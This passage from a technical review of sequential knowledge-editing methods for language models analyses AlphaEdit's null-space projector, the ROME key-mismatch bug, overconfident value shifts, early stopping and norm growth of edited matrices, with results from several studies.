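Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. To avoid working with 100,000 columns, they use K₀K₀ᵀ, which has one row and one column for each entry of a key. It has the same null space, because if xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, multiplying on the right by x gives ‖K₀ᵀx‖² = 0. The eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the keys lie along that direction. AlphaEdit discards every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and makes the rest the columns of a matrix U. The projector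 P = UUᵀ then removes the part of any key that lies along the discarded directions.

The editor looks for the Δ that minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²,

where K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and their target values, and Kₚ holds the keys of all earlier edits. The first term stores the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects earlier edits. The solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹,

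where R holds the value shifts. Here λ penalizes the size of the update, whereas in MEMIT it sets the weight of the old facts. The published formula has λ = 1, and later studies use 10. P depends only on K₀, so the editor computes it once and reuses it for every edit.

For the first edit, with a single key k, the formula reduces to δ(Pk)ᵀ/(λ + kᵀPk). The fraction of δ that leaks to another key k′ is kᵀPk′/(λ + kᵀPk), which replaces the overlap coefficient p. If the null space were exact, Pk′ would be zero for every key in K₀, and nothing would leak to those keys. But Pk would also be zero for any edited key that is a combination of keys in K₀, so the edit would do nothing.

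### Why the protection is only approximate

GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 entries, and 100,000 keys will generally span a space of that size. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so its true null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit can make edits only because it treats small eigenvalues as zero. Existing keys therefore still use the directions it keeps for edits, though rarely.

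K₀ is also a finite sample of keys from the unedited model, so P gradually becomes outdated as edits to several layers shift the keys.

Projection eliminates leakage in the directions ordinary keys use most but increases it in the others. It can't reduce the average squared leak over ordinary keys below ROME's, which is already the minimum for a given value shift. In the earlier example, where C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and the edited key is (1, 1), ROME leaks about 1% of the shift to the key (1, 0) and 99% to (0, 1). If we ignore λ, a projector that discards the first direction leaks 0% and 100% instead, and the average squared leak rises slightly, from 0.99 to 1.

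In BetaEdit's experiments, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B and measured the leakage as ‖WₙK₀ − V₀‖, the total change in the matrix's outputs for the existing keys. It grew steadily under AlphaEdit, with or without the term for earlier edits, and was often larger than under MEMIT. They attribute the model's eventual corruption to this leakage. But AlphaEdit withstands more edits than MEMIT on this model, so total leakage can't determine when an editor fails. Which outputs change may matter more, since the measure counts harmless and damaging changes equally.

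### New edits compete for the same directions

Earlier edits also take up room in the directions that AlphaEdit keeps. For a single new edit, the formula implies that the matrix makes only a fraction s/(1 + s) of the intended shift, where

s = kᵀP(PKₚKₚᵀP + λI)⁻¹Pk.

The penalty protects old edits by weakening new ones that resemble them. Adding keys to Kₚ can lower s but never raise it. Suppose the projected key Pk has a squared length of 100 and λ is 10. The first edit makes 91% of its intended shift. If one earlier edit had the same projected key, the new edit makes 48% of its shift, and if nine did, it makes 10%. Earlier edits whose projected keys are perpendicular to Pk don't reduce the shift.

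*EvoEdit* (2025) measures this crowding with ‖PKₚ‖, the norm of the earlier edits' keys after projection. Under AlphaEdit, this norm grows in every layer measured. Some growth is inevitable because each edit adds a column to Kₚ, but the growth still shows that a fixed projector leaves the earlier edits' keys inside the space where new edits are written. EvoEdit updates P after each batch to exclude the directions of the keys just edited, and ‖PKₚ‖ then stays flat for up to 10,000 edits.

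Excluding those directions completely would remove one direction for each edit whose key is linearly independent of the others, so GPT-2 XL would have none left after 6,400 such edits. AlphaEdit's softer penalty sets no hard limit on the number of edits, but it doesn't make more directions available.

### How long AlphaEdit lasts

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. On CounterFact, the model edited with their method scored 98.9 for edit success, 94.2 for generalization and 67.9 for locality, compared with 65.7, 64.7 and 51.6 with MEMIT. With their method, the model's scores on six tests of general ability stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits. Locality was 89.5 before editing, however, so the edits disturbed neighboring facts even while general ability looked intact.

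Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these results with the official code and continued to 10,000 edits. The table compares their CounterFact scores for Llama-3-8B with those from other studies.

| Edits | Study | Success / generalization / locality |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Fang and colleagues | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 |
| 2,000 | Suresh and Hariharan | 99.3 / 93.4 / 69.0 |
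| 5,000 | Suresh and Hariharan | 49.0 / 49.7 / 49.5 |
| 10,000 | Suresh and Hariharan | 69.4 / 60.8 / 52.9 |
| 10,000 | Gupta and colleagues | 72.7 / 63.4 / 52.9 |
| 20,877, one at a time | Liu and colleagues (*Norm Anchors*) | 66.3 / 58.8 / 50.0 |

The two studies that reached 10,000 edits in batches of 100 have closely matching results. The result at 5,000 edits is odd because it looks like a completely ruined model that later recovered. Even more strangely, GPT-J's edit success fell to 48.3 at 5,000 edits and returned to 97.8 at 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real. An error in the 5,000-edit evaluation seems more likely, since GPT-J's general ability declined only gradually over the same range.

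Llama-3-8B's loss of general ability is clearer. Its scores on several tasks declined steadily after roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits. Its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

Text quality may suffer much earlier. Suresh and Hariharan found that generated text was incoherent after 2,000 edits, although the probability-based scores matched the original ones. Fixing one fault in the text-generation code helped the unedited models but not the edited ones. They couldn't determine whether the remaining problem came from the code or the edits.

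AlphaEdit also works better on some models than on others. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, edit success was 99.8 for Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3 for Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma's extra normalization step after the feed-forward module rescales the edit. Phi-3 also failed, but its scores were near 50 before any editing, so we can learn little about AlphaEdit from that test.

### The conflicting results on Qwen2.5-7B

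The results of two 2026 studies of AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B seem to conflict. In *Norm Anchors*, Liu and colleagues applied all 19,086 edits in their ZsRE stream, and the model still gave 97.3% of the edited answers. Anand found that the model scored at chance level on MMLU after 1,000 edits.

| | Liu and colleagues (*Norm Anchors*) | Anand |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
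| Edits | 19,086 from ZsRE, one at a time | 1,000 from CounterFact, in batches |
| Software | Official AlphaEdit code and settings | EasyEdit, with 20,000 samples for K₀K₀ᵀ instead of 100,000 |
| Edit success | 97.3% | 100% |
| Locality | 40.2% (38.6% before editing) | Unremarkable |
| General ability | Declines more than with norm anchoring | MMLU 0.2750 |

The main results are compatible, because one is edit success and the other is general ability. Both studies found high edit success. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also reports 100% edit success for AlphaEdit on CounterFact, with the same Instruct model that Anand used. None of these scores rules out a loss of general ability.

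The findings still differ on how soon performance declines. In the long ZsRE run, the model answered unrelated questions about as well as before, which a ruined model normally can't do. Liu and colleagues also tracked Qwen's general ability during a CounterFact run, and they report that the gap between their method and earlier editors was most visible late in the sequence. Anand's model broke down much sooner, and the damage extended beyond multiple-choice questions. When given retrieved documents, it answered 2.9% of questions correctly, compared with 59.2% before editing.

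Differences in setup, such as edit order, could explain this. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues applied the same 4,000 CounterFact edits in three different orders, and AlphaEdit's overall editing score after 1,500 edits ranged from 54.7 to 82.8. The smaller sample may also matter, because small samples tend to underestimate the smallest eigenvalues, which AlphaEdit uses to choose its directions. But MEMIT used the same statistics and lost little on MMLU, so the sample alone didn't cause a large loss in every editor. Running MMLU after the first 1,000 edits in both setups would show whether the studies disagree.

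### What actually preserves the model

Unlike plain MEMIT, AlphaEdit projects the update, penalizes its size, and protects earlier edits. Fang and colleagues credit the projection for AlphaEdit's better results. When they added it to MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE (an editor that limits how much updates distort the weight matrix), editing scores rose by an average of 28.2% and general ability by 42.7%.

In the FisherEdit experiments, AlphaEdit's performance depended much more on λ than on its projector. Yang and colleagues found that the projector on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was almost equal to the identity matrix, and so barely changed the edits, because only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the threshold. When they switched the projector off without changing λ, edit success, generalization and locality stayed nearly the same over most of the range of λ they tested. Editing performance collapsed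 when λ was 0.00001 and largely recovered when it was 10.

Without the projector, AlphaEdit's formula contains only the keys of edited facts and a penalty on the size of the update, so it has no information about existing knowledge. If AlphaEdit worked mainly by avoiding existing keys, switching off the projector should have reduced locality sharply.

The two studies may still be compatible. Yang and colleagues' ablation measures editing scores but not general ability, and the few dozen most heavily used directions could matter more for reading an exam question than for recalling a neighboring fact. The projection may also help editors like MEMIT more than it helps AlphaEdit, because they lack AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of an edit.

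Making the projector stricter by lowering the eigenvalue threshold removed more directions from the edit and improved locality, but edit success and generalization dropped sharply. We would expect this if new and existing facts use many of the same directions.

The term for earlier edits has clearer support. In tests on Llama-3-8B, BetaEdit (Liu and colleagues) found that adding it to either MEMIT or AlphaEdit improved both edit success and MMLU scores over 2,000 edits. The MMLU gain is surprising because the term doesn't include general knowledge. Liu and colleagues explain the gain by proving that, if no two updates point in opposing directions, the term makes the sum of all updates smaller. When a new key overlaps with earlier ones, the term keeps the editor from writing to the shared part again, so updates don't accumulate there.

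To check whether a stronger penalty alone could explain this, they doubled MEMIT's weight on old facts from 15,000 to 30,000. They also tried replacing the keys of earlier edits with keys from randomly chosen subjects. Both changes reduced the total update somewhat, but editing performance dropped notably. Protecting the keys already edited therefore works better than adding the same kind of penalty elsewhere. This supports the idea that interference between edits is a cause of decline, although the smaller total update could also explain why general ability is preserved.

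### What the successors change

BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty on changes to existing values, keeps the term for earlier edits, and recalculates the projector every 1,000 edits to cover both existing knowledge and earlier edits. Using the stricter CounterFact measure, Liu and colleagues report that BetaEdit remains effective after 10,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, while most existing editors have near-zero edit success by then. This is consistent with both existing facts and earlier edits needing protection, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

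FisherEdit drops the projector and penalizes changes to individual weights according to their importance. Its objective is

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ Σ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²,

where Fᵢⱼ is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to weight Wᵢⱼ. Yang and colleagues estimate it once, from 1,000 MMLU questions. For a single token, this gradient is the key's j-th entry times the sensitivity of the loss to the j-th weight's output, entry i. The penalty is therefore high where existing keys are active and the model's predictions also depend on the result. K₀K₀ᵀ captures only the first of these.

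On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FisherEdit scored 75.7 on locality, compared with 73.3 for AlphaEdit, and the two were nearly equal on edit success and generalization. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FisherEdit scored 71.1 on generalization, compared with 64.2 for AlphaEdit, and locality differed little. The gains are modest, but they show that an editor can match AlphaEdit without reserving any directions. FisherEdit's importance values come from MMLU questions, so a good MMLU score would be weaker evidence for it than for other editors.

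The size of the value shifts matters even when the projector, and therefore the set of allowed directions, stays the same. Gupta and colleagues changed only when AlphaEdit stops optimizing a new value, ending the search once the new answer became the most probable one. This kept the editor from pushing each new answer far beyond what the model needed to produce it. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, edit success was 88.4 instead of 72.7, generalization was 82.1 instead of 63.4, and general ability lasted longer.

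## Single updates that are far too large

Stopping the search for a new value early helps AlphaEdit because even a well-aimed edit does harm if it is too large. The norm of a ROME update is

‖ΔW‖ = ‖δ‖ · ‖C⁻¹k‖ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

An update can be far too large because the denominator in its formula is close to zero, or because the value shift δ is longer than the edit needs. A fault in ROME's code sometimes produced near-zero denominators, and one such edit could ruin a model. Overlong value shifts occur with many editing methods, and their damage builds up gradually.

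### Edits that ruin a model on their own

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh model and counted the model as collapsed if its perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences rose above 1,000. ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7b, out of 21,919 edits.

The harmful edits looked ordinary. One that changed the organization Canada belongs to from NATO to FIFA was enough to ruin GPT-J. In the worst case, GPT-J's perplexity rose from 50 to over 184,000, and its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 75.4% to 51.9%. Locality scores did not always reflect the damage. When an edit changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275, but its locality score was perfect.

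These counts amount to one harmful edit in about 260 for GPT-J and about 285 for GPT-2 XL. In a random sequence, we would expect the first harmful edit after a few hundred edits on average, though sometimes much sooner or later. That fits the early ROME runs by Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, which broke suddenly after about 100 to 1,000 edits.

### Two different keys in one equation

Two groups independently traced these collapses to the same fault: Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of ROME*, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*. ROME's derivation uses a single key k, the average over several random openings. The published code used k in some places and, in others, the key u that the model produces without any opening:

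ΔW = (v − Wu)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹u).

With a single key, the denominator is the squared length of the whitened key, so it is always positive and is small only if the whitened key is short. With two keys, it is an inner product, which can be close to zero or negative even when both keys are long.

The faulty update still maps u to v exactly, so checking only the edited key would not reveal the error. But the fraction of the shift that leaks to any other key k′ is kᵀC⁻¹k′/(kᵀC⁻¹u), which is larger than the overlap coefficient p by a factor of kᵀC⁻¹k/(kᵀC⁻¹u).

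For example, suppose that C is the identity matrix, each value is a single number, and the edit calls for a shift of 3. Let k be (1, 0, 0) and u be (0.02, 1, 0). The correct denominator is 1, but the faulty one is 0.02. The table shows how much the output changes for each key.

| Key | Correct formula | Formula as coded |
|---|---|---|
| k, with openings: (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 150 |
| u, without an opening: (0.02, 1, 0) | 0.06 | 3 |
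| An unrelated fact: (0.1, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 15 |

The code gives u the intended shift of 3, but it moves the unrelated fact by five times that amount.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in the collapse cases and 9.60 in ordinary ones. The averages were 0.04 and 12.78 in GPT-J, and 0.01 and 2.63 in Llama-2-7b. The numerators differed much less, and in Llama-2-7b they were smaller in the collapse cases. A denominator 240 times too small, as in GPT-2 XL, would turn a 1% leak into a disturbance more than twice as long as the intended shift.

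### Why the first token is special

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a subject that was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to. Adding a random opening before the subject moves it out of first position and drastically changes its key.

First tokens also have unusually similar keys. In the layer of GPT-2 XL that ROME edits, their average distance from their center was 0.58, compared with 13.90 for later tokens. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the harmful prompts, the subjects' keys returned to the normal range. Position encoding explains only part of the effect. Giving the first token the second token's position vector lowered average perplexity after the harmful edits from 19,878 to 1,398 in GPT-2 XL, but only from 28,835 to 26,978 in GPT-J.

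Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8B survive these edits because their software adds a start marker to every prompt, so the subject is never first. All three collapsed when Yang and colleagues removed the marker. Even with the marker, 21 edits still ruin Llama-2-7b, and most of them involve names that end in a period, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr." These edits also have tiny denominators, but nobody has explained why.

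The faulty version of ROME is still in circulation. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, ran ROME on GPT-2 XL through EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods. An edit that moved China to Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt, raised perplexity 50-fold. Edits with a longer subject at the start ("Sri Lanka") or a single-token subject in the middle of the prompt ("Germany") caused no comparable rise. Recent comparisons that run ROME through EasyEdit may therefore still be measuring the effects of this fault.

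### What remained after the fix

Using the averaged key k throughout the formula prevents the single-edit collapses. Among the harmful edits to GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity fell from 26,085 to 70.7, close to the unedited model's 68.8. But most of these edits then failed. Only 5% succeeded in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2-7b, while the success rate for ordinary edits is usually above 90%. They failed because a prompt that starts with the subject produces u, not k. In the small example, the corrected formula shifts the output for k by 3 but the output for u by only 0.06.

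Yang and colleagues got around this by also adding random text before the prompt at test time. Success rose to 100% in both GPT models, but generalization reached only 17% in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J. Keys can also change with the wording when the subject isn't the first token. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compares the subject's key in original and rephrased prompts across layers 5 to 25. The two keys were less alike in deeper layers, and ROME's edits generalized less well there.

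Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli tested two corrected versions of ROME: r-ROME, which uses k everywhere, and p-ROME, which uses u everywhere. The table shows CounterFact scores for GPT-J after 5,000 edits, made one at a time.

| Version | Success / generalization / locality |
|---|---|
| Original code | 62.4 / 59.1 / 52.1 |
| r-ROME | 97.9 / 96.2 / 59.5 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 / 94.1 / 52.6 |

Both versions kept nearly all their edits, so part of the early evidence for sudden collapse came from an implementation fault, but that fault did not cause the gradual decline. With r-ROME, locality was 80.6 when each edit was made to a fresh model and about 21 points lower after the long run. The updates also kept growing, though smoothly, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli acknowledge that general ability still declines at scale. On the real-world facts that Thede and colleagues collected, even a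 corrected ROME collapsed within a few hundred edits.

The fault can't explain the collapses under MEMIT either. For one edit in one layer, MEMIT's update is δ(C₀⁻¹k)ᵀ/(1 + s), and s is never negative, so the denominator is at least 1. No single CounterFact edit with MEMIT caused a collapse, but sequences of them did. Yang and colleagues took the 107 edits that had each ruined at least one model under ROME and applied them in sequence to Llama-2-7b with MEMIT. Perplexity rose from 37 to about 68,500, whereas 107 ordinary edits raised it only to 100. With norm-limited fine-tuning and MEND, an editor that trains an auxiliary network, the ordinary edits were about as destructive as those 107.

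### Targets that gradient descent pushes too far

The other source of oversized updates is δ itself. An editor finds the target value v by gradient descent on −log P, where P is the probability of the new answer. This loss keeps falling as P approaches 1, so the search continues long after the model would give the new answer.

A rough calculation shows how much this could lengthen δ. Suppose the new answer starts at a probability of 0.1%. Its log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), are −6.9. Reaching 50% means raising them by 6.9, and reaching 99% means raising them by 11.5. If log-odds rose in proportion to the length of δ, reaching 99% instead of 50% would make δ two-thirds longer and every leak two-thirds larger.

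Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, showed that edited models give the new answer to questions it doesn't fit. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college Microsoft's founder attended. Across such two-step questions, GPT-J's average probability of giving the new answer rose from 0.27% to 41.03% after a ROME edit and to 25.80% after a MEMIT edit.

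The problem is much worse for questions that share the edited subject than for those that share only the relation. On other questions about the edited subject, such as when Microsoft was founded, ROME raised the probability of the edited answer from 0.63% to 54.15%. On questions about the same relation for other subjects, such as who founded Amazon, the probability rose only from 0.31% to 2.51%. We would expect this difference because prompts about one subject have nearly the same key.

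Several standard remedies for overfitting did little. Editing in larger batches hardly helped, and training on paraphrases made most scores worse. Adding other facts about the same subject helped. Zhang and colleagues also proposed a constraint that makes the edited model process the question more like an unedited model that has the new fact in its prompt. With ROME on GPT-J, this cut the probability of the edited answer on two-step questions from 41.03% to 11.12%, while generalization fell from 99.3 to 96.3. These experiments didn't test long sequences of edits. *REACT* (2025) still treats this kind of overfitting as an open problem.

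An edited answer can dominate the model's processing, as an example in *KnowledgeDebugger* shows. Benz and colleagues decoded the internal vector at each layer of GPT-2 XL before and after an edit at layer 17 that changed Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, a token linked to South Africa first appeared among the ten most likely at layer 39. After it, "Germany" was already the most likely token at layer 24.

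### Stopping once the answer is the most likely

Gupta and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assign to edited facts with those for facts recalled without editing. Unedited Llama-3-8B gives the correct answers to CounterFact prompts an average probability of 0.49. After single edits, the new answers averaged 0.99 with EMMET, 0.77 with MEMIT and 0.75 with AlphaEdit. The last two may be lower because those methods don't fully reach the target value. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports similar figures for ROME, with confidence above 99% for edited facts and about 60% for facts the model had already learned. Despite this higher confidence, later fine-tuning disrupted the edited facts more.

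As a remedy, Gupta and colleagues propose most-probable early stopping, which ends the search once the new answer is the model's top prediction for every random opening placed before the prompt. The rule still needs tuning, because some combinations of editor, model and dataset work better with up to five extra steps. It also cuts EMMET's time per edit on Llama-3-8B from 7.65 to 1.86 seconds.

The table shows the effect on Llama-3-8B. The probabilities come from single edits, and the scores are for CounterFact after 10,000 edits in batches of 100.

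| Editor | Probability of new answer, without → with early stopping | Success / generalization / locality without | Success / generalization / locality with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.77 → 0.41 | 49.7 / 49.3 / 51.3 | 65.8 / 57.6 / 50.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.75 → 0.33 | 72.7 / 63.4 / 52.9 | 88.4 / 82.1 / 56.5 |
| EMMET | 0.99 → 0.61 | 85.0 / 75.1 / 49.1 | 93.0 / 86.1 / 55.7 |

Edits that start out less confident are thus more likely to survive. The theory of interference predicts this if early stopping shortens the value shifts, because later edits then disturb earlier ones less. But shorter shifts also slow the growth of the edited matrix, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

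Early stopping preserved general ability, averaged over six tasks, for longer under MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but it didn't prevent the decline. It made little difference under EMMET. This counts against the view that overconfident edits cause the loss of general ability, because EMMET's edits were the most overconfident and early stopping made them much less so. Each task had only 100 questions, so the tests could have missed a small benefit.

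The effect of early stopping on the edits themselves also varies. On ZsRE, it raised AlphaEdit's edit success on Llama-3-8B from 89.3 to 93.5 but changed MEMIT's and EMMET's by less than half a point. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, it lowered CounterFact success from 94.0 to 91.4 and generalization from 79.9 to 73.7. The new answers there had an average probability of 0.14, compared with 0.39 for facts the model already knew, so the search had probably stopped too soon for MEMIT, which already falls short of its target.

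Early stopping also leaves the overlap between keys unchanged, so each edit still leaks the same fraction of its shift to other keys. Gupta and colleagues had to combine early stopping with a limit on the growth of the edited matrix to make 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B without losing the model's general ability.

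## Growth of the edited matrix

Early stopping shortens each edit, but the edits still add up in the same few matrices. Gupta and colleagues, who developed ENCORE, tracked the norms of these matrices while making 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both change the second feed-forward matrix in layers 4 to 8. By the end, these matrices had grown to more than ten times their original norm under MEMIT and about twice under AlphaEdit, while the matrices in the other layers had not changed. The edited matrices' norms rose with every update.

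This growth isn't inevitable, because an update could also point against the existing weights and shrink the matrix. But Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, found it with every editor they tried: ROME, MEMIT, MEND and PMET, a variant of MEMIT. They also found that the norms of Llama-2-7B's matrices rose in ordinary training, both during further pretraining on 20 billion tokens of Python code and during fine-tuning on 110,000 programming questions, with or without LoRA. They don't consider the growth harmful there, because all the matrices grow together, whereas an editor enlarges a few and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

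### Why a few enlarged layers can dominate

A transformer adds the output of every module to a running total, called the residual stream. The vector from which the model predicts the next token is therefore a sum:

h_final = h₀ + Σ aₗ + Σ mₗ,

where h₀ is the token's initial vector, aₗ is the output of attention in layer l, and mₗ is the output of the feed-forward module. Each module rescales the stream to a standard size before reading it, so the relative sizes of the terms matter more than their absolute sizes. If every term doubled, the rescaling would undo the change.

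If only one term grows, the sum turns toward it. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length lies 45 degrees from each. Doubling the first vector brings the sum within 27 degrees of it, and making it ten times as long brings the sum within 6 degrees. After rescaling, the second vector contributes only about a tenth of the total length, even though that vector hasn't changed.

Gupta and colleagues looked for this effect by running the edited models on 30,000 passages from Wikipedia. They measured the length of each module's output as a share of the total length of all modules' outputs. In the unedited Llama-3-8B, the feed-forward output of layer 8 accounted for 1% of the total. After 10,000 edits, it accounted for 7% under AlphaEdit and almost 40% under MEMIT. The five layers edited by MEMIT accounted for a combined 85%.

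One interpretation, called "importance hacking", is that edits succeed partly because the edited layers' contributions to the model's output outweigh those of the other layers. The model then loses abilities that depend on the other layers. However, edits can succeed without this dominance, since ENCORE makes edits that work while keeping each layer's share of the output close to its share in the unedited model.

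A share of summed lengths is also only a rough measure of influence, because vectors that point in opposite directions partly cancel. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that ROME edits left the length of the residual stream unchanged up to the edited layer but reduced it in later layers. After 2,000 edits, the stream was about half its original length at layer 40. A larger output from the edited layer would normally make the stream longer, so either that output partly cancels what is already there or later modules add less than before. The edited layer can gain influence in both cases, but not simply by adding a longer vector to an otherwise unchanged sum.

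### How growth can feed on itself

In *Norm Anchors*, Liu and colleagues attribute the growth to a feedback loop. They start from ROME's formula with C = I, which leaves out the whitening and reduces the update to δkᵀ/‖k‖². The squared norm of the matrix then follows an exact rule:

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖²,

where v_old = Wₙ₋₁k is the value before the edit and v_new is the value after it.

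This follows from splitting the matrix into a part that acts along k and a part that acts on everything perpendicular to k. The first part is v_old kᵀ/‖k‖², and its squared norm is ‖v_old‖²/‖k‖². The edit replaces v_old with v_new in this part and leaves the other part unchanged. The squared norms of the two parts add up to that of the whole matrix, so the edit changes the matrix's squared norm by (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖².

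The norm therefore depends on the lengths of the values and not on how far they move. Suppose the key has length 1 and an edit changes the value from (3, 0) to (−3, 0). The value shifts by 6, so the values of facts with overlapping keys may also move a long way, but the norm stays the same. An edit from (3, 0) to (4, 0) shifts the value by only 1 but raises the squared norm by 7. Norm growth and interference are different effects, although longer targets usually increase both.

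For a general C, the same rule holds with C^(−1/2)k in place of k and WC^(1/2) in place of W. The squared norm of WC^(1/2) equals the average squared length of the matrix's output on ordinary text. This makes it a better measure of the matrix's effect on the residual stream than the plain norm, which also includes changes in directions that ordinary keys rarely use.

The rule alone doesn't make growth exponential. For that, Liu and colleagues rely on three patterns that they observed in their editing runs:

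- The keys keep about the same length, so 1/‖k‖² stays near a constant K.
- The average of ‖v_old‖² is about s_old‖W‖² + b_old.
- The average of ‖v_new‖² is about s_new‖W‖² + b_new, and s_new is larger than s_old.

Putting these into the exact rule gives

average ‖Wₙ‖² ≈ g‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + K(b_new − b_old), where g = 1 + K(s_new − s_old).

Since g is greater than 1, the squared norm compounds with each edit, and even a g slightly above 1 produces large growth over many edits. If g is 1.001 and we ignore the constant term, the norm is 1.65 times its original size after 1,000 edits and about 12 times after 5,000. The tenfold growth that Gupta and colleagues saw over 10,000 edits would require a g of only 1.00046, and AlphaEdit's twofold growth would require 1.00014.

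The key pattern is that s_new exceeds s_old. A larger matrix returns longer values, and the editor starts its search for a target from the value the matrix already returns. Exponential growth also requires the added vector to get longer as the matrix grows. If the search always added a vector of the same length, perpendicular to the old value, the squared norm would rise by a fixed amount per edit, and the norm would grow only like √n. The added vector plausibly does get longer, because a fixed addition makes less difference to a longer residual stream after rescaling, so the search would have to add more to change the answer.

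An experiment in *More Edits, More Stable* fits this account. Over 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's individual updates grew steadily larger, while updates from editors that normalize by running statistics stayed bounded.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the logarithm of the norm against the number of MEMIT edits for Llama-3-8B and GPT-J. The lines were nearly straight, as they should be if the norm grows exponentially. This is more a consistency check than an independent prediction, because all three patterns come from the same kind of editing run. Liu and colleagues also report that edit success falls as the norm rises, but this is weak evidence of cause and effect, since any two quantities that change steadily during a run will be strongly correlated.

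### ENCORE's limit on each update

If growth causes the decline, limiting it should help. ENCORE adds a penalty on the size of the change to MEMIT's objective:

λₚ Σ‖W′kᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + Σ‖W′kⱼ − vⱼ‖² + λₙ‖W′ − W‖².

The first two terms are MEMIT's, with its weight on old facts written as λₚ. Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives MEMIT's solution with one extra term:

W′ = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹.

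For CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, λₚ is 15,000 and λₙ is 20.

The extra term mainly limits changes in rarely used directions, where MEMIT makes its biggest changes. It has little effect in directions that ordinary keys use heavily, because C₀ is already large there. Suppose C₀ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and the edited key is (1, 1). Setting λₙ to 1 makes the update a third smaller, but it also reduces the edit from 50% to 34% of its intended shift. The leak to the common key (1, 0) rises slightly, from 0.50% to 0.66% of the intended shift. The penalty therefore makes the change to the matrix smaller by weakening the edit, and it does not protect common keys better.

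The table shows CounterFact results for Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits. Repetitive text has low entropy. Liu and colleagues measured an entropy of 569 for the unedited model.

| Editor | Success / generalization / locality | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 / 49.3 / 51.3 | 373 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 / 57.6 / 50.3 | 561 |
| MEMIT with norm constraint | 85.7 / 77.1 / 58.5 | 367 |
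| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 / 78.2 / 60.1 | 524 |

The norm constraint preserved the edits much better than early stopping did, but the model's text remained as repetitive as with plain MEMIT. Early stopping restored varied text, but many edits failed. The failed edits and the repetitive text may therefore have partly different causes. The constraint accounted for most of the improvement in general ability in Llama-2-7B, whereas Llama-3-8B needed both measures.

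The constraint doesn't always help. On GPT-2 XL, it changed the three CounterFact scores by one point or less. After 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, plain MEMIT had an edit success rate of 96.5%, and the constraint lowered this to 90.4%.

ENCORE's penalty limits the change made by each batch of edits but not the total change over a sequence, because W in its formula is the matrix left by the previous batch. Penalizing the distance from the unedited matrix W₀ instead would replace RK₁ᵀ with RK₁ᵀ − λₙ(W − W₀), and the added term would pull the weights back toward their original values at every step.

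This may explain why ENCORE failed in a longer test. Liu and colleagues ran it one edit at a time on real-world facts that Thede and colleagues collected. ENCORE collapsed at around 25,000 edits, and by 32,541 edits its success rate had fallen to 4.8%.

### Norm-Anchor Scaling

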